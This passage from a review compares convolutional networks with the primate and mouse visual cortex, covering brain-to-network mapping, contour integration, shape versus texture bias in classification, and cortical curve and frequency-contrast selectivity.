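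In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) therefore tried a stricter test. They used a linear mapping to translate recorded brain activity into the activity of one layer of VGG-16, then let the rest of the network produce an answer. If V4 really corresponds to a middle layer, V4 activity from a monkey looking at a car should work best when fed into that layer and make the network answer "car". In two sets of human scans and one set of macaque recordings, every area worked best when connected to a late layer, including V1 in the human scans. A conventional analysis of the same macaque data gave the usual ordered match, so the disagreement comes from the method and not from unusual data.

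The researchers propose that the inferior temporal cortex (IT) sends information about the object back to earlier areas. In the macaque recordings, activity in V4 at first predicted later activity in IT. But for the part of the activity that could drive the network's answer, IT predicted V4 first. This is compatible with an initial forward pass from simple to complex features, followed by feedback that reduces the difference between areas. However, prediction over time does not prove that one area caused the change in the other.

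Errors in the translation could also grow as they pass through the network, which would put early layers at a disadvantage in this test. Sexton and Love found that VGG-16 tends to remove added noise instead of amplifying it, and that early layers did match when the researchers used the image itself in place of brain data. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) proposes another way to evaluate the match between models and brains.

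### Contours from a plain hierarchy

The brain has feedback connections, but not every task necessarily requires them. People can easily see a smooth path of short, separated line segments among others with random orientations. Many theories of this ability, called contour integration, rely on lateral connections between cells in the same area or on feedback from later areas. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) tested whether AlexNet, which has neither kind of connection, could do it. Each image contained 256 small striped patches. In half of the images, 12 of the patches lined up to form a path, and in the matching images the same 12 patches had random orientations.

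When AlexNet had been trained only to classify photographs, a simple classifier reading the activity of its layers detected a path of aligned patches at most 68 per cent of the time. After further training on contours, the best layer reached 94.3 per cent, but early layers remained poor at the task. Moving the patches up to eight pixels off the path, while keeping their directions, brought performance close to chance, so the network was using the patches' alignment and not just the similar orientations of neighbours.

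Doshi and colleagues identified two properties that a network needs to detect contours as people do. The first is a gradual increase in receptive field size from layer to layer. They built versions of AlexNet with the same number of layers and filters, but with receptive fields of only 11 to 33 pixels in the fifth layer instead of 195. These networks classified photographs nearly as well as AlexNet, but using the fifth layer's output, they detected contours only 52 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for AlexNet. Letting a later layer combine information from the whole image did not close the gap.

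The second property is a bias towards gentle curves. A network trained on contours of many curvatures detected sharply winding paths better than people do, and its responses to individual images correlated weakly (0.19) with the accuracy of 78 human participants. For a network trained on paths that turn by about 20 degrees from one patch to the next, the correlation was 0.77, close to the limit set by the consistency of the human data. Doshi and colleagues chose 20 degrees because it gave the best match to the human data among 16 curvatures, so the agreement partly results from that choice, although they did not train the network on human responses.

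The experiment shows that a forward hierarchy can join local edges into long contours, although it needed special training. It does not show that the brain uses this method. Doshi and colleagues suggest that lateral and feedback connections clean up the early signals, and that later stages with larger receptive fields join them into a contour.

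## Texture, local shape and global shape in classification

The sixth claim of the hierarchical picture is that a network recognizes an object by the shape it assembles from edges and parts. InceptionV1 contains detectors for curves, wheels and dogs' heads, but its final answer may still depend on other evidence, such as texture. A photograph of a cat shows both its fur and its outline, and a network that used only the fur would usually be right. To separate the effects of shape and texture, researchers make images that lack one of them or that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

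In these experiments, texture means a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or brickwork. Global shape is an object's overall outline and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is a short piece of contour or a small part, such as the handle of a mug. The sixth claim is about global shape, which later layers are supposed to assemble from local shapes.

### Silhouettes, figurines and scrambled outlines

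Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. People in pilot tests named the shapes easily. VGG-19, a plain chain of 19 layers trained on ImageNet, named the shape as its first answer for five images and the texture for four. Most of its other first answers matched neither, such as "hatchet" for an aeroplane covered in otter fur. The network gave the shape's name a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, summarizes this as networks classifying by texture when texture and shape conflict, which fits the results for the animals but not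 for the man-made objects.

VGG-19 did worse on glass figurines and outline drawings. Its top answer was wrong for all 20 figurines, including "web site" for a goose, and for all 40 drawings. It did better on plain black silhouettes, with the correct name among its top five answers for 20 out of 40. These silhouettes differ only in their outlines, so the network must use some information about shape. But when the same figures were white on black, the correct name was in the top five for only seven.

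From the network's errors, Baker and colleagues proposed that such networks use local contours and ignore how they fit together. For a silhouette of a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, the network's answers included "warplane" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall. To test the proposal, the researchers cut up six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and rearranged the pieces. The correct name stayed among the network's five highest answers for five of the six. Ten students who saw each object for one second recognized 97 per cent of the intact objects but only 23 per cent of the rearranged ones. The researchers also made images that kept an object's overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. People recognized these without difficulty, but VGG-19 failed.

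Six objects are a small sample. The network assigned the correct name more than twice as much probability, on average, when the silhouette was intact as when its parts were rearranged, so their arrangement had some effect. A sawtooth edge also adds many small corners that are rare in photographs, which might disrupt a network regardless of which features it normally uses.

### Classifying photographs from small patches

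Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a network that cannot use global shape. They modified ResNet-50 so that its last units respond to patches at most 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide, depending on the version, in images 224 pixels wide. BagNet scores each patch for every ImageNet class and averages the scores over the image, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result. An image of five loose wheels could therefore score higher for "bicycle" than an image of a complete bicycle.

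BagNet ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.6 per cent of test photographs with 33-pixel patches and 80.5 per cent with 17-pixel patches, the latter about the same as AlexNet. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object are arranged.

The highest-scoring patches in BagNets include fingers in front of a greenish background, which are evidence for a tench because anglers hold the fish up for the camera, and printed text, which is evidence for a book jacket. Fingers and letters are small shapes, so BagNets show the value of small regions rather than of texture alone.

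Brendel and Bethge ran two further experiments to test whether ordinary networks work in a similar way. In one, they scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves which filters tend to respond together but not where they respond. (The diversity term in feature visualization uses the same kind of statistic.) VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people find many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. However, the algorithm measures these joint responses in a network's hidden layers, so its images may preserve exactly what a network like VGG-16 responds to. The algorithm also does not work with ResNets, so it is unclear how widely the result applies.

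The other experiment covered parts of each photograph. Let ℓ(x) be the network's score for a class, xᵢ the image with patch i covered, and x_all the image with all the chosen patches covered. For a BagNet,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_all) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(xᵢ)]

as long as the patches are far enough apart. If covering a bicycle's wheel lowers the score by 2 and covering its saddle lowers it by 1, covering both lowers it by 3. A network that checked how the wheel and the saddle fit together would generally lose some other amount. VGG-16 came close to obeying this rule for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks followed it less closely, so BagNets are a better model of VGG-16 than of its successors.

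### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested how networks classify images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories using style transfer, a method that repaints one photograph with the surface of another. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly in separate images. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit feedback in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right answer.

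Each percentage below is a share of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Other participants, whom the researchers told to ignore shape and choose the texture, still chose the shape much of the time.

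The first column is now a standard measure, known as shape bias:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 that classified 11.7 per cent of such images by shape and 48.4 per cent by texture. Its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5 per cent. The formula leaves out the other 39.9 per cent, for which the network's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture.

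Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise without any improvement in recognizing shapes. Hermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to work out how far an image had been rotated, then retrained only its final layers to classify photographs. Its shape bias was 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 for a similar network trained on labels throughout. The difference came from texture choices, which made up 29.8 per cent of the rotation-trained network's choices and 48.2 per cent of the other's, while the share of shape choices was almost the same, at 14.2 and 13.5 per cent.

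The result also depends on how the images are made. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture on a white background, much as Baker and colleagues had done, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

### How training changes the preference

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a convolutional network can learn to rely on shape by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. After training on these images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81 per cent. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had the correct class among its top five for 70.0 per cent of ordinary photographs but only 10.0 per cent of the repainted ones, even after training on them. ResNet-50 scored 92.9 and 79.0 per cent on the same tests. Small patches are therefore not enough to classify the repainted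 images, and ResNet-50 learned to combine evidence from larger areas when trained on them.

Hermann and colleagues investigated the source of the bias in ordinary training. They first used large letters made of small copies of another letter, for which shape and texture should be equally easy to identify. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Replacing convolution with attention, the main operation in transformers, lowered the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. Both results suggest that the bias comes mainly from the training data and not from convolution itself.

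One cause was random cropping, a routine training step that shows the network a randomly chosen part of each photograph, which can be as little as 8 per cent of its area. Such a crop often cuts off most of the object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface. When Hermann and colleagues cropped every photograph around its centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. They then returned to random crops and added other changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

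| Training | Shape choices | Texture choices | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Random noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger distortions | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
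| Three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Unlike in the rotation experiment, the share of shape choices more than tripled, so the network got better at naming shapes. The last three changes lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by several points, probably because texture is useful there. For example, many of ImageNet's dog breeds have similar outlines but different coats.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, give an example of this drawback. They compared a standard network with a version whose filter weights are spaced three pixels apart, so that each filter covers a larger area. They trained only the final layer of each network, on several small collections of images. The modified network was more accurate than the standard one on sketches (57.6 per cent against 54.5) but much less accurate on dog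 breeds (45.0 per cent against 71.5). Sawada and colleagues describe texture bias as inherent in convolutional networks, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the earlier training experiments.

A closer resemblance to the brain does not guarantee a preference for shape either. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 20.3 per cent in CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the ventral stream and the best of its family at matching neural and behavioural data. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that networks predict ventral stream activity mainly because they represent texture as the brain does.

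### Shape information that the answer does not reflect

A network that classifies an image by its texture may still represent the shape in its hidden layers. Baker and colleagues called this the latency problem, and two studies addressed it by examining those layers directly.

Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained simple classifiers to name either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the activity of one layer. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier named the shape correctly 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent. At the end of ResNet-50's convolutional layers, it scored 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. Guessing would give 6.25 per cent. Accuracy for shape fell in the later layers of both networks, so the final stages discard some of this information. The classifier could have used local contours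 as well as whole outlines, because the images contain both.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tested whether a ResNet-50 encodes object outlines. They froze the network and trained a small set of extra layers, called a read-out, to mark which pixels belong to an object. The score is the area where the marked and true regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover. The frozen network scored 79.8, almost as high as one trained throughout for this task (82.2) and well above one with random weights (58.0).

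They also tried a simpler read-out, with one extra layer, on each of the network's five stages. A separate task also required the read-out to classify each pixel.

| Stage | Object marked | Object marked and named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |

A simple read-out locates objects equally well from stage 4 and stage 5, but it classifies them much better from stage 5. Islam and colleagues were surprised by how much shape information the early stages contain. But on the last stage of a network with random weights, the same read-out scored 48.0 for locating objects and 6.1 for classifying them, so the results from the first two stages are little evidence that those stages learned shape.

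A read-out could also mark an object's pixels without fully representing its shape, for example by separating a dog's fur from the grass around it. When Islam and colleagues replaced the textures in the test images, the ImageNet network's score for marking objects dropped from over 70 to 45.7, and its score for naming them was 8.5. The network trained on repainted photographs scored 60.3 for marking objects and 26.4 for naming them. Even a network with a strong shape bias often located an object without assigning its parts to the right class.

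Islam and colleagues also estimated how many units encode shape and how many encode texture by comparing responses to pairs of images that shared either an outline or a texture. They attributed 349 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage to shape and 692 to texture. Training on repainted photographs changed these numbers to 536 and 477. But the same method also finds 276 shape units in a BagNet whose units each respond to a patch no wider than 9 pixels. Most of what the method counts as shape may therefore be short pieces of contour.

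### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict experiment does not measure what a network relies on. A network might classify cue-conflict images by texture because texture is more prominent in them, even if the network depends more on shape in ordinary photographs.

They make three objections to the design. The first is that the textures also contained colour and pieces of contour. This was almost unavoidable for man-made objects, because Geirhos and colleagues had used photographs of many copies of the object side by side, so the "texture" of a bottle was a crowd of bottles. The second is that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture more of the image than shape. The third is that the icons participants clicked on were outlines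 of objects, which may have prompted people to think about shape, though this can at most explain the human results. The control with filled silhouettes supports the second objection, because its images had a white background and the networks' preference for texture was weaker there.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of evidence at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

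- To suppress global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces were about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths out fine variation but keeps strong edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

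Twenty people took the same test. They saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and chose either a written category name or a button marked "not clear". The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
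| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet50 kept most of its accuracy without texture but lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy without local shape. The same design did much better after modern training, which lasts longer and distorts the photographs in more ways. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, had similar results. But modern training did not help MobileNetV3. CLIP, a transformer that learned to match images with captions, came closest to the human figures.

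Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs did, presumably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

### How far to trust the percentages

Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape much more than texture. By their measures, the bilateral filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in a photograph, whereas shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18 per cent of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5 and 27.6 per cent may therefore reflect how much of each cue they removed. They could not simply strengthen the filter, because a stronger blur removed more texture but also damaged shape.

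Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To control for this, Burgert and colleagues drew the borders of the pieces onto unshuffled photographs.

| ResNet50 | Borders only, 4 by 4 | Shuffled, 4 by 4 | Borders only, 8 by 8 | Shuffled, 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| Modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |

Adding only the borders of an 8 by 8 grid reduced the standard network's accuracy by almost half, though shuffling reduced it much more. With the same grid, the network with modern training did as badly as the standard one when only the borders were present, but far better on shuffled photographs. Its advantage therefore probably did not come from learning to ignore borders, which modern training might teach because it includes distortions such as pasting a piece of one photograph into another. The control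 did not include the 6 by 6 grid, so it cannot be used to subtract the effect of the borders from the main result.

Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the photographs that a ResNet50 classified with the most confidence, which probably made texture look less important than it is. In such clear examples, the network can often use other cues when one is missing. In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88 per cent of the classes.

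The scoring was also stricter for networks than for people. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50 per cent. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the highest-scoring category as the network's answer, the standard ResNet50's figure for local shape rose from 28 to 36 per cent. The order of the cues stayed the same, so that order is more reliable than any single percentage.

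### Why local shape does not rescue the hierarchy

These results weaken the claim that networks classify mainly by texture, but they don't support the earlier account in which edges build up to a global shape. After the 3 by 3 shuffle, a dog's head may be below its legs and its tail in the middle, yet the standard ResNet50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy. A network that recognized dogs by their overall outline should have lost much more. People kept even more of their accuracy, so this test doesn't show that people and networks differ. A piece a third as wide as the photograph can contain a whole face, which may be enough for a person or a network to classify the image.

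A piece a sixth as wide as the image usually contains only an eye or part of an ear. The sharp drop at this size suggests that the standard network relies on contours and parts roughly 37 to 75 pixels wide. InceptionV1's curve detectors cover areas up to 91 pixels wide, so the finer shuffle would disrupt features like these, even though they are far from whole objects.

The drop also shows a limit of BagNets as a model of the standard ResNet50. A BagNet classifies photographs well from patches 33 pixels wide, slightly smaller than the pieces in the 6 by 6 grid. If the ResNet50 worked the same way, shuffling should have reduced its accuracy less, even allowing for the borders. It seems to combine evidence over areas larger than a BagNet's patches but smaller than most objects.

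Burgert and colleagues' conclusion is therefore close to Baker and colleagues' 2018 proposal that networks use local contours but not global shape. It seems to conflict with the texture studies partly because of what they count as "texture", which included pieces of contour in the cue-conflict experiment and can include a beak or a finger in BagNets. Modern training does make networks better at classifying images under the finer shuffle. But this isn't evidence that they have started to use global shape, because a network that classifies images correctly after their pieces are rearranged can do without global shape in those images.

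### Present, used or decisive

The experiments address three questions that people often treat as one.

| Question | Way to test it | Answer for standard ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network contain shape features? | Trace the weights, or read shape from the hidden layers | Yes, including curves and some arrangements of parts |
| Does it use them on ordinary photographs? | Remove the features or the evidence for them | It uses local shape heavily, and global shape much less |
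| Do they decide the answer when texture disagrees? | Cue conflict | Usually not, but training can change this |

The sixth claim is about what the network uses to classify images. A network can contain a detector that contributes little to its answers. A cue can also be essential when cues agree, as they do in nearly every photograph, even if the network usually follows another cue when they conflict. The shuffled photographs test use only indirectly, because they change the image rather than the network. Olah's experiment, which removed the unit for a right-facing head and neck, is more direct evidence, but only for that unit.

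In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues respond to the view that networks detect only texture. They acknowledge that many of the papers behind this view are careful, but say that news articles adopted stronger versions and that the belief is now common. They think the debate suffers because people lack clear terms to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object. Researchers may not be able to tell the two apart using photographs alone.

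InceptionV1's weights show that its dog-head circuit takes account of which way a head faces and where the neck is, neither of which would matter to a fur detector. This is good evidence against the claim that networks contain only texture detectors, but it doesn't settle how much such circuits contribute to the final classification. In the cue-conflict experiment, a network of the same design as InceptionV1 chose the texture more than twice as often as the shape.

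## What visual cortex shows when tested for the same features

InceptionV1 departs from Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy in several ways, but it may still match the brain in these respects, because neuroscientists never settled whether the cortex itself fits that hierarchy. Some of them have tested animals and people for features like those in networks, and found several matches and some clear differences.

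### Disputes over the cortical hierarchy

Physiologists have evidence both for and against the step from simple to complex cells. In 1971 Klaus-Peter Hoffmann and Jonathan Stone measured how quickly cells in the cat's visual cortex respond to an electric pulse in the fibres that lead there. Some complex cells responded so quickly that their input probably came straight from the thalamus, not through simple cells. But in 1998 José-Manuel Alonso and Luis Martinez recorded from simple and complex cells simultaneously and found that some complex cells tended to fire just after a simple cell in the layer below, as they would if the simple cell excited them. Both routes may exist. Frances Chance, Sacha Nelson and Larry Abbott proposed a third possibility in 1999. In their model all the cells receive the same kind of input, and strong excitation between neighbours that prefer different phases turns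 simple cells into complex ones.

A separate dispute concerns what these cells detect. From the late 1960s, some vision scientists argued that cells in V1 measure spatial frequency, so that each cell responds to stripes of one width and orientation, whether or not the image contains an edge. A checkerboard can distinguish the two views. Its edges are horizontal and vertical, but its strongest wave components are diagonal. For squares of width w these components are

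cos(πx/w) · cos(πy/w) = ½ cos(π(x + y)/w) + ½ cos(π(x − y)/w)

The right-hand side describes two sets of diagonal stripes, which repeat every 1.41w. In 1979 Russell De Valois, Karen De Valois and E. William Yund showed checkerboards to cats and monkeys. Cells responded best when the diagonal components, not the edges, were at the cells' preferred orientation. A Gabor filter would behave the same way, so the experiment fits the standard model of a simple cell but not the common description of that cell as an edge detector. The result also makes detectors for frequency contrast less surprising, because a visual system that starts by measuring frequencies can compare them across space.

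Signals also take several routes through the cortex. Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim (2020), in *Visual Functions of Primate Area V4*, describe extensive connections between V4 and the rest of the ventral stream, the dorsal stream (which deals largely with motion and location), the frontal cortex and several structures below the cortex. Even the step from V1 to V2 is poorly understood. Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024), in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, traced the V1 cells that connect to small sites in V2 where cells share a preferred orientation. These V1 cells preferred a broad range of orientations, with a strong bias towards that of the V2 site. The researchers accept that features become more complex along the pathway, but write that the circuit mechanisms responsible have not been identified.

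In 2005 Olshausen and Field estimated that researchers had explained about 15 per cent of V1. They multiplied the share of V1 cells that experiments had sampled adequately by the share of those cells' responses that models could predict. They blamed the low figure on biases in the choice of cells and stimuli. Electrodes tend to pick up large, active cells, and an experimenter who presents only bars and gratings can only find preferences for bars and gratings. Both fractions were guesses, so the exact percentage matters little, but later experimenters took the two biases seriously.

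### Curves in V4

Physiologists had found curve-sensitive cells in animals before anyone studied InceptionV1's curve detectors, so the match between the two was not a prediction. In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) recorded from V4 in two macaques. They made 366 closed shapes by systematically combining bulges, points and hollows, and tested each of 109 cells with the whole set at least three times.

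No cell preferred a single overall shape. One responded strongly to certain crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged figures, which had a sharp point near the bottom left in common. Pasupathy and Connor described such preferences with a formula. They divided each outline into parts and predicted the response r as

r = max over parts p of k · exp(−(cₚ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(θₚ − μ_θ)² / 2σ_θ²)

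Here cₚ is the curvature of part p, on a scale from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp point, and θₚ is the part's direction from the centre of the shape. The cell's response peaks at k for a part with curvature μ_c in direction μ_θ, and the two σ values set how quickly the response falls as a part deviates from these values. Because the formula takes the maximum, one matching part is enough for a strong response, whatever the rest of the outline looks like. The formula fitted the responses much better than formulas based on the orientation of edges or of the whole shape.

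This supports the claim that the cortex represents complex shapes through simpler parts. It also shows how easily a cell can look polysemantic. A varied set of drawings reveals that the cell has one preference, but someone who saw only the crescent, the triangle and the teardrop might conclude that it responds to unrelated things.

Unlike the network's curve detectors, V4 cells respond according to where a part lies relative to the centre of the shape. When Pasupathy and Connor moved shapes around within the receptive field, the cells' preferences did not depend on exactly where the preferred part fell. A curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to an arc at one place in its receptive field, wherever the rest of the object is.

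The 109 cells also can't be used to estimate how common such preferences are, because Pasupathy and Connor chose them partly for their responses to shapes. They isolated 409 cells, often passed over those that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of bars, and chose 222 that responded to curves, angles, ellipses or stars. They completed enough tests on 109 of these.

Imaging covers more of V4 at once. Tang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, found patches less than a millimetre across where cells prefer curved contours to straight ones. Within these patches, cells that prefer circles and cells that prefer particular curve orientations form smaller clusters, though neighbouring cells vary a lot. The clusters resemble the network's families of curve and circle detectors, except that the units in a network layer have no physical arrangement.

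The evidence for combing, the extra response to short lines at right angles to a curve, is much weaker because it comes from a single V4 cell. Circuit researchers noticed the resemblance after they had found combing in networks, and a few images in a large set of optimized images would probably look combed by chance.

### Complex patterns in V1

Selectivity for curves may arise before V4. In *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2018) used a microscope and a fluorescent marker to record the activity of hundreds of cells at once in the superficial layers of V1. This method reduces the bias towards cells that an electrode can isolate. One monkey saw 9,500 drawn stimuli, of which 1,600 were edges, bars and gratings and the rest were curves, corners, crosses and combinations of these. The other saw about half of them.

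The team classified a cell as curvature-selective if every stimulus that produced more than half the cell's maximum response contained a curve, and used the same rule for corners and crosses. Any cell that responded to a bar, edge or grating at more than half its maximum counted as an ordinary orientation cell, even if it preferred a curve.

| | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells analysed | 765 | 816 |
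| Curvature-selective | 57 | 53 |
| Corner-selective | 77 | 93 |
| All cells selective for complex patterns | 44% | 51% |
| Curvature-selective cells: best curve against best bar, edge or grating | 4.3 times | 4.7 times |

More than 70 per cent of the cells that preferred complex patterns were also tuned to orientation, though they responded weakly to bars. A physiologist who tested them only with bars would have recorded them as typical V1 cells. One cell responded to the smooth edge of a disc, but a tiny bump or dent on that edge almost eliminated its response.

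The choice of stimuli could have inflated the percentages. The complex patterns outnumbered the simple ones by about five to one, so they had more chances to include one that suited a cell or produced a high response through noise. Noise is an unlikely explanation for most of the curvature-selective and corner-selective cells, because the study required a twofold difference and checked responses across repeated trials. But all the stimuli were artificial. *A Large Dataset of Macaque V1 Responses to Natural Images* calls the nature of the V1 code controversial for this reason, and reports the responses of 1,689 cells to between 30,000 and 50,000 natural images, recorded to help resolve the controversy. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) partly supported the original finding by identifying cells in the same superficial layers that are not tuned to orientation but respond strongly to plaids (two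 crossing gratings).

These cells are consistent with the claim that edges come first. Most thalamic fibres end in a deeper layer of V1, so the superficial cells could receive their input from oriented cells nearby. The hierarchy would then largely hold, but several of its steps would take place within V1. This complicates pairing V1 with a network's first layer, because macaque V1 appears to contain both oriented filters and curve detectors, which are four layers apart in InceptionV1.

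### The best stimuli for mouse cells

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) applied feature visualization to living cells to avoid relying on drawn stimuli, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They showed mice about 5,000 photographs and recorded from more than 2,000 V1 cells in each animal. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's responses, then used it to optimize an image for each of 150 cells. Over the following days they showed these images to the same mice and recorded from the same cells.

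Many of the images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dots and curved strokes, and did not look like Gabor filters. To test whether this difference affected the cells' responses, the researchers used the model to find the best Gabor filter for each cell and showed it to one of the mice along with the optimized images. Of the 150 cells, 131 responded more strongly to the optimized image, 93 of them significantly so. Only 2 responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor filter.

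*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports receptive fields that resemble Gabor filters, based on recordings from 14,504 mouse V1 cells with reliable responses. This seems to conflict with the findings above, but the paper measured linear receptive fields. A linear receptive field is the single set of weights that best predicts a cell's responses as a weighted sum of pixels. Walker and colleagues also found linear fields of this shape in some of their cells. Because a linear field averages over many stimuli, it can look like a Gabor filter even when the cell's strongest response requires a corner. Similarly, maps made with spots of light failed to predict how Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells would respond.

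Photographs rarely excite a cell as strongly as its optimized image does. On average, only 1.6 per cent of photographs produced more than half the response to the optimized image, and 0.04 per cent produced more than three-quarters. But the photographs that produced the strongest responses closely resembled the optimized images, which suggests that the corners and strokes are not artefacts of the optimization.

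Researchers have since applied the method to macaques. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a search for the images that excite cells in V1 and V4 most and least, and reports that both sets of images show structured, coherent features. If so, a description of what excites a cell covers only part of its behaviour. Cammarata makes the same criticism of early work on network units.

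### Frequency contrast in mouse V1

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if a network could predict a feature unknown to biologists that they could then find. Some neuroscientists, they added, had named high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported mouse cells that closely parallel these detectors.

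They extended the method of Walker and colleagues from one optimized image per cell to twenty. Each image had to produce at least 85 per cent of the maximum response in the model while differing from the others as much as possible. The diversity term in feature visualization serves the same purpose. The cell tolerates whatever varies across the twenty images. The method worked correctly on simulated cells. The images for a simple cell were all alike, and those for a complex cell showed the same stripes at different phases.

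Many real cells fit neither type. They required a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field but responded to any patch cut from a particular texture in another part. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it by measuring the responses of 401 cells in eight mice to three sets of images. Images with a fixed part and a texture part produced 86 per cent of the response to the original twenty, but images made entirely of texture produced only 31 per cent.

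The texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part in about 77 per cent of 1,200 randomly chosen cells. To test whether this helps detect object boundaries, the researchers took photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked, and replaced the bird and the background with gratings. They searched for the image that most excited each cell in the model. That image contained a boundary for 99.1 per cent of the cells, compared with 17 per cent of simulated simple cells and 25 per cent of simulated complex cells.

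| Difference across the preferred boundary | Share of mouse cells |
|---|---|
| Spatial frequency only | 39.2% |
| Orientation only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |

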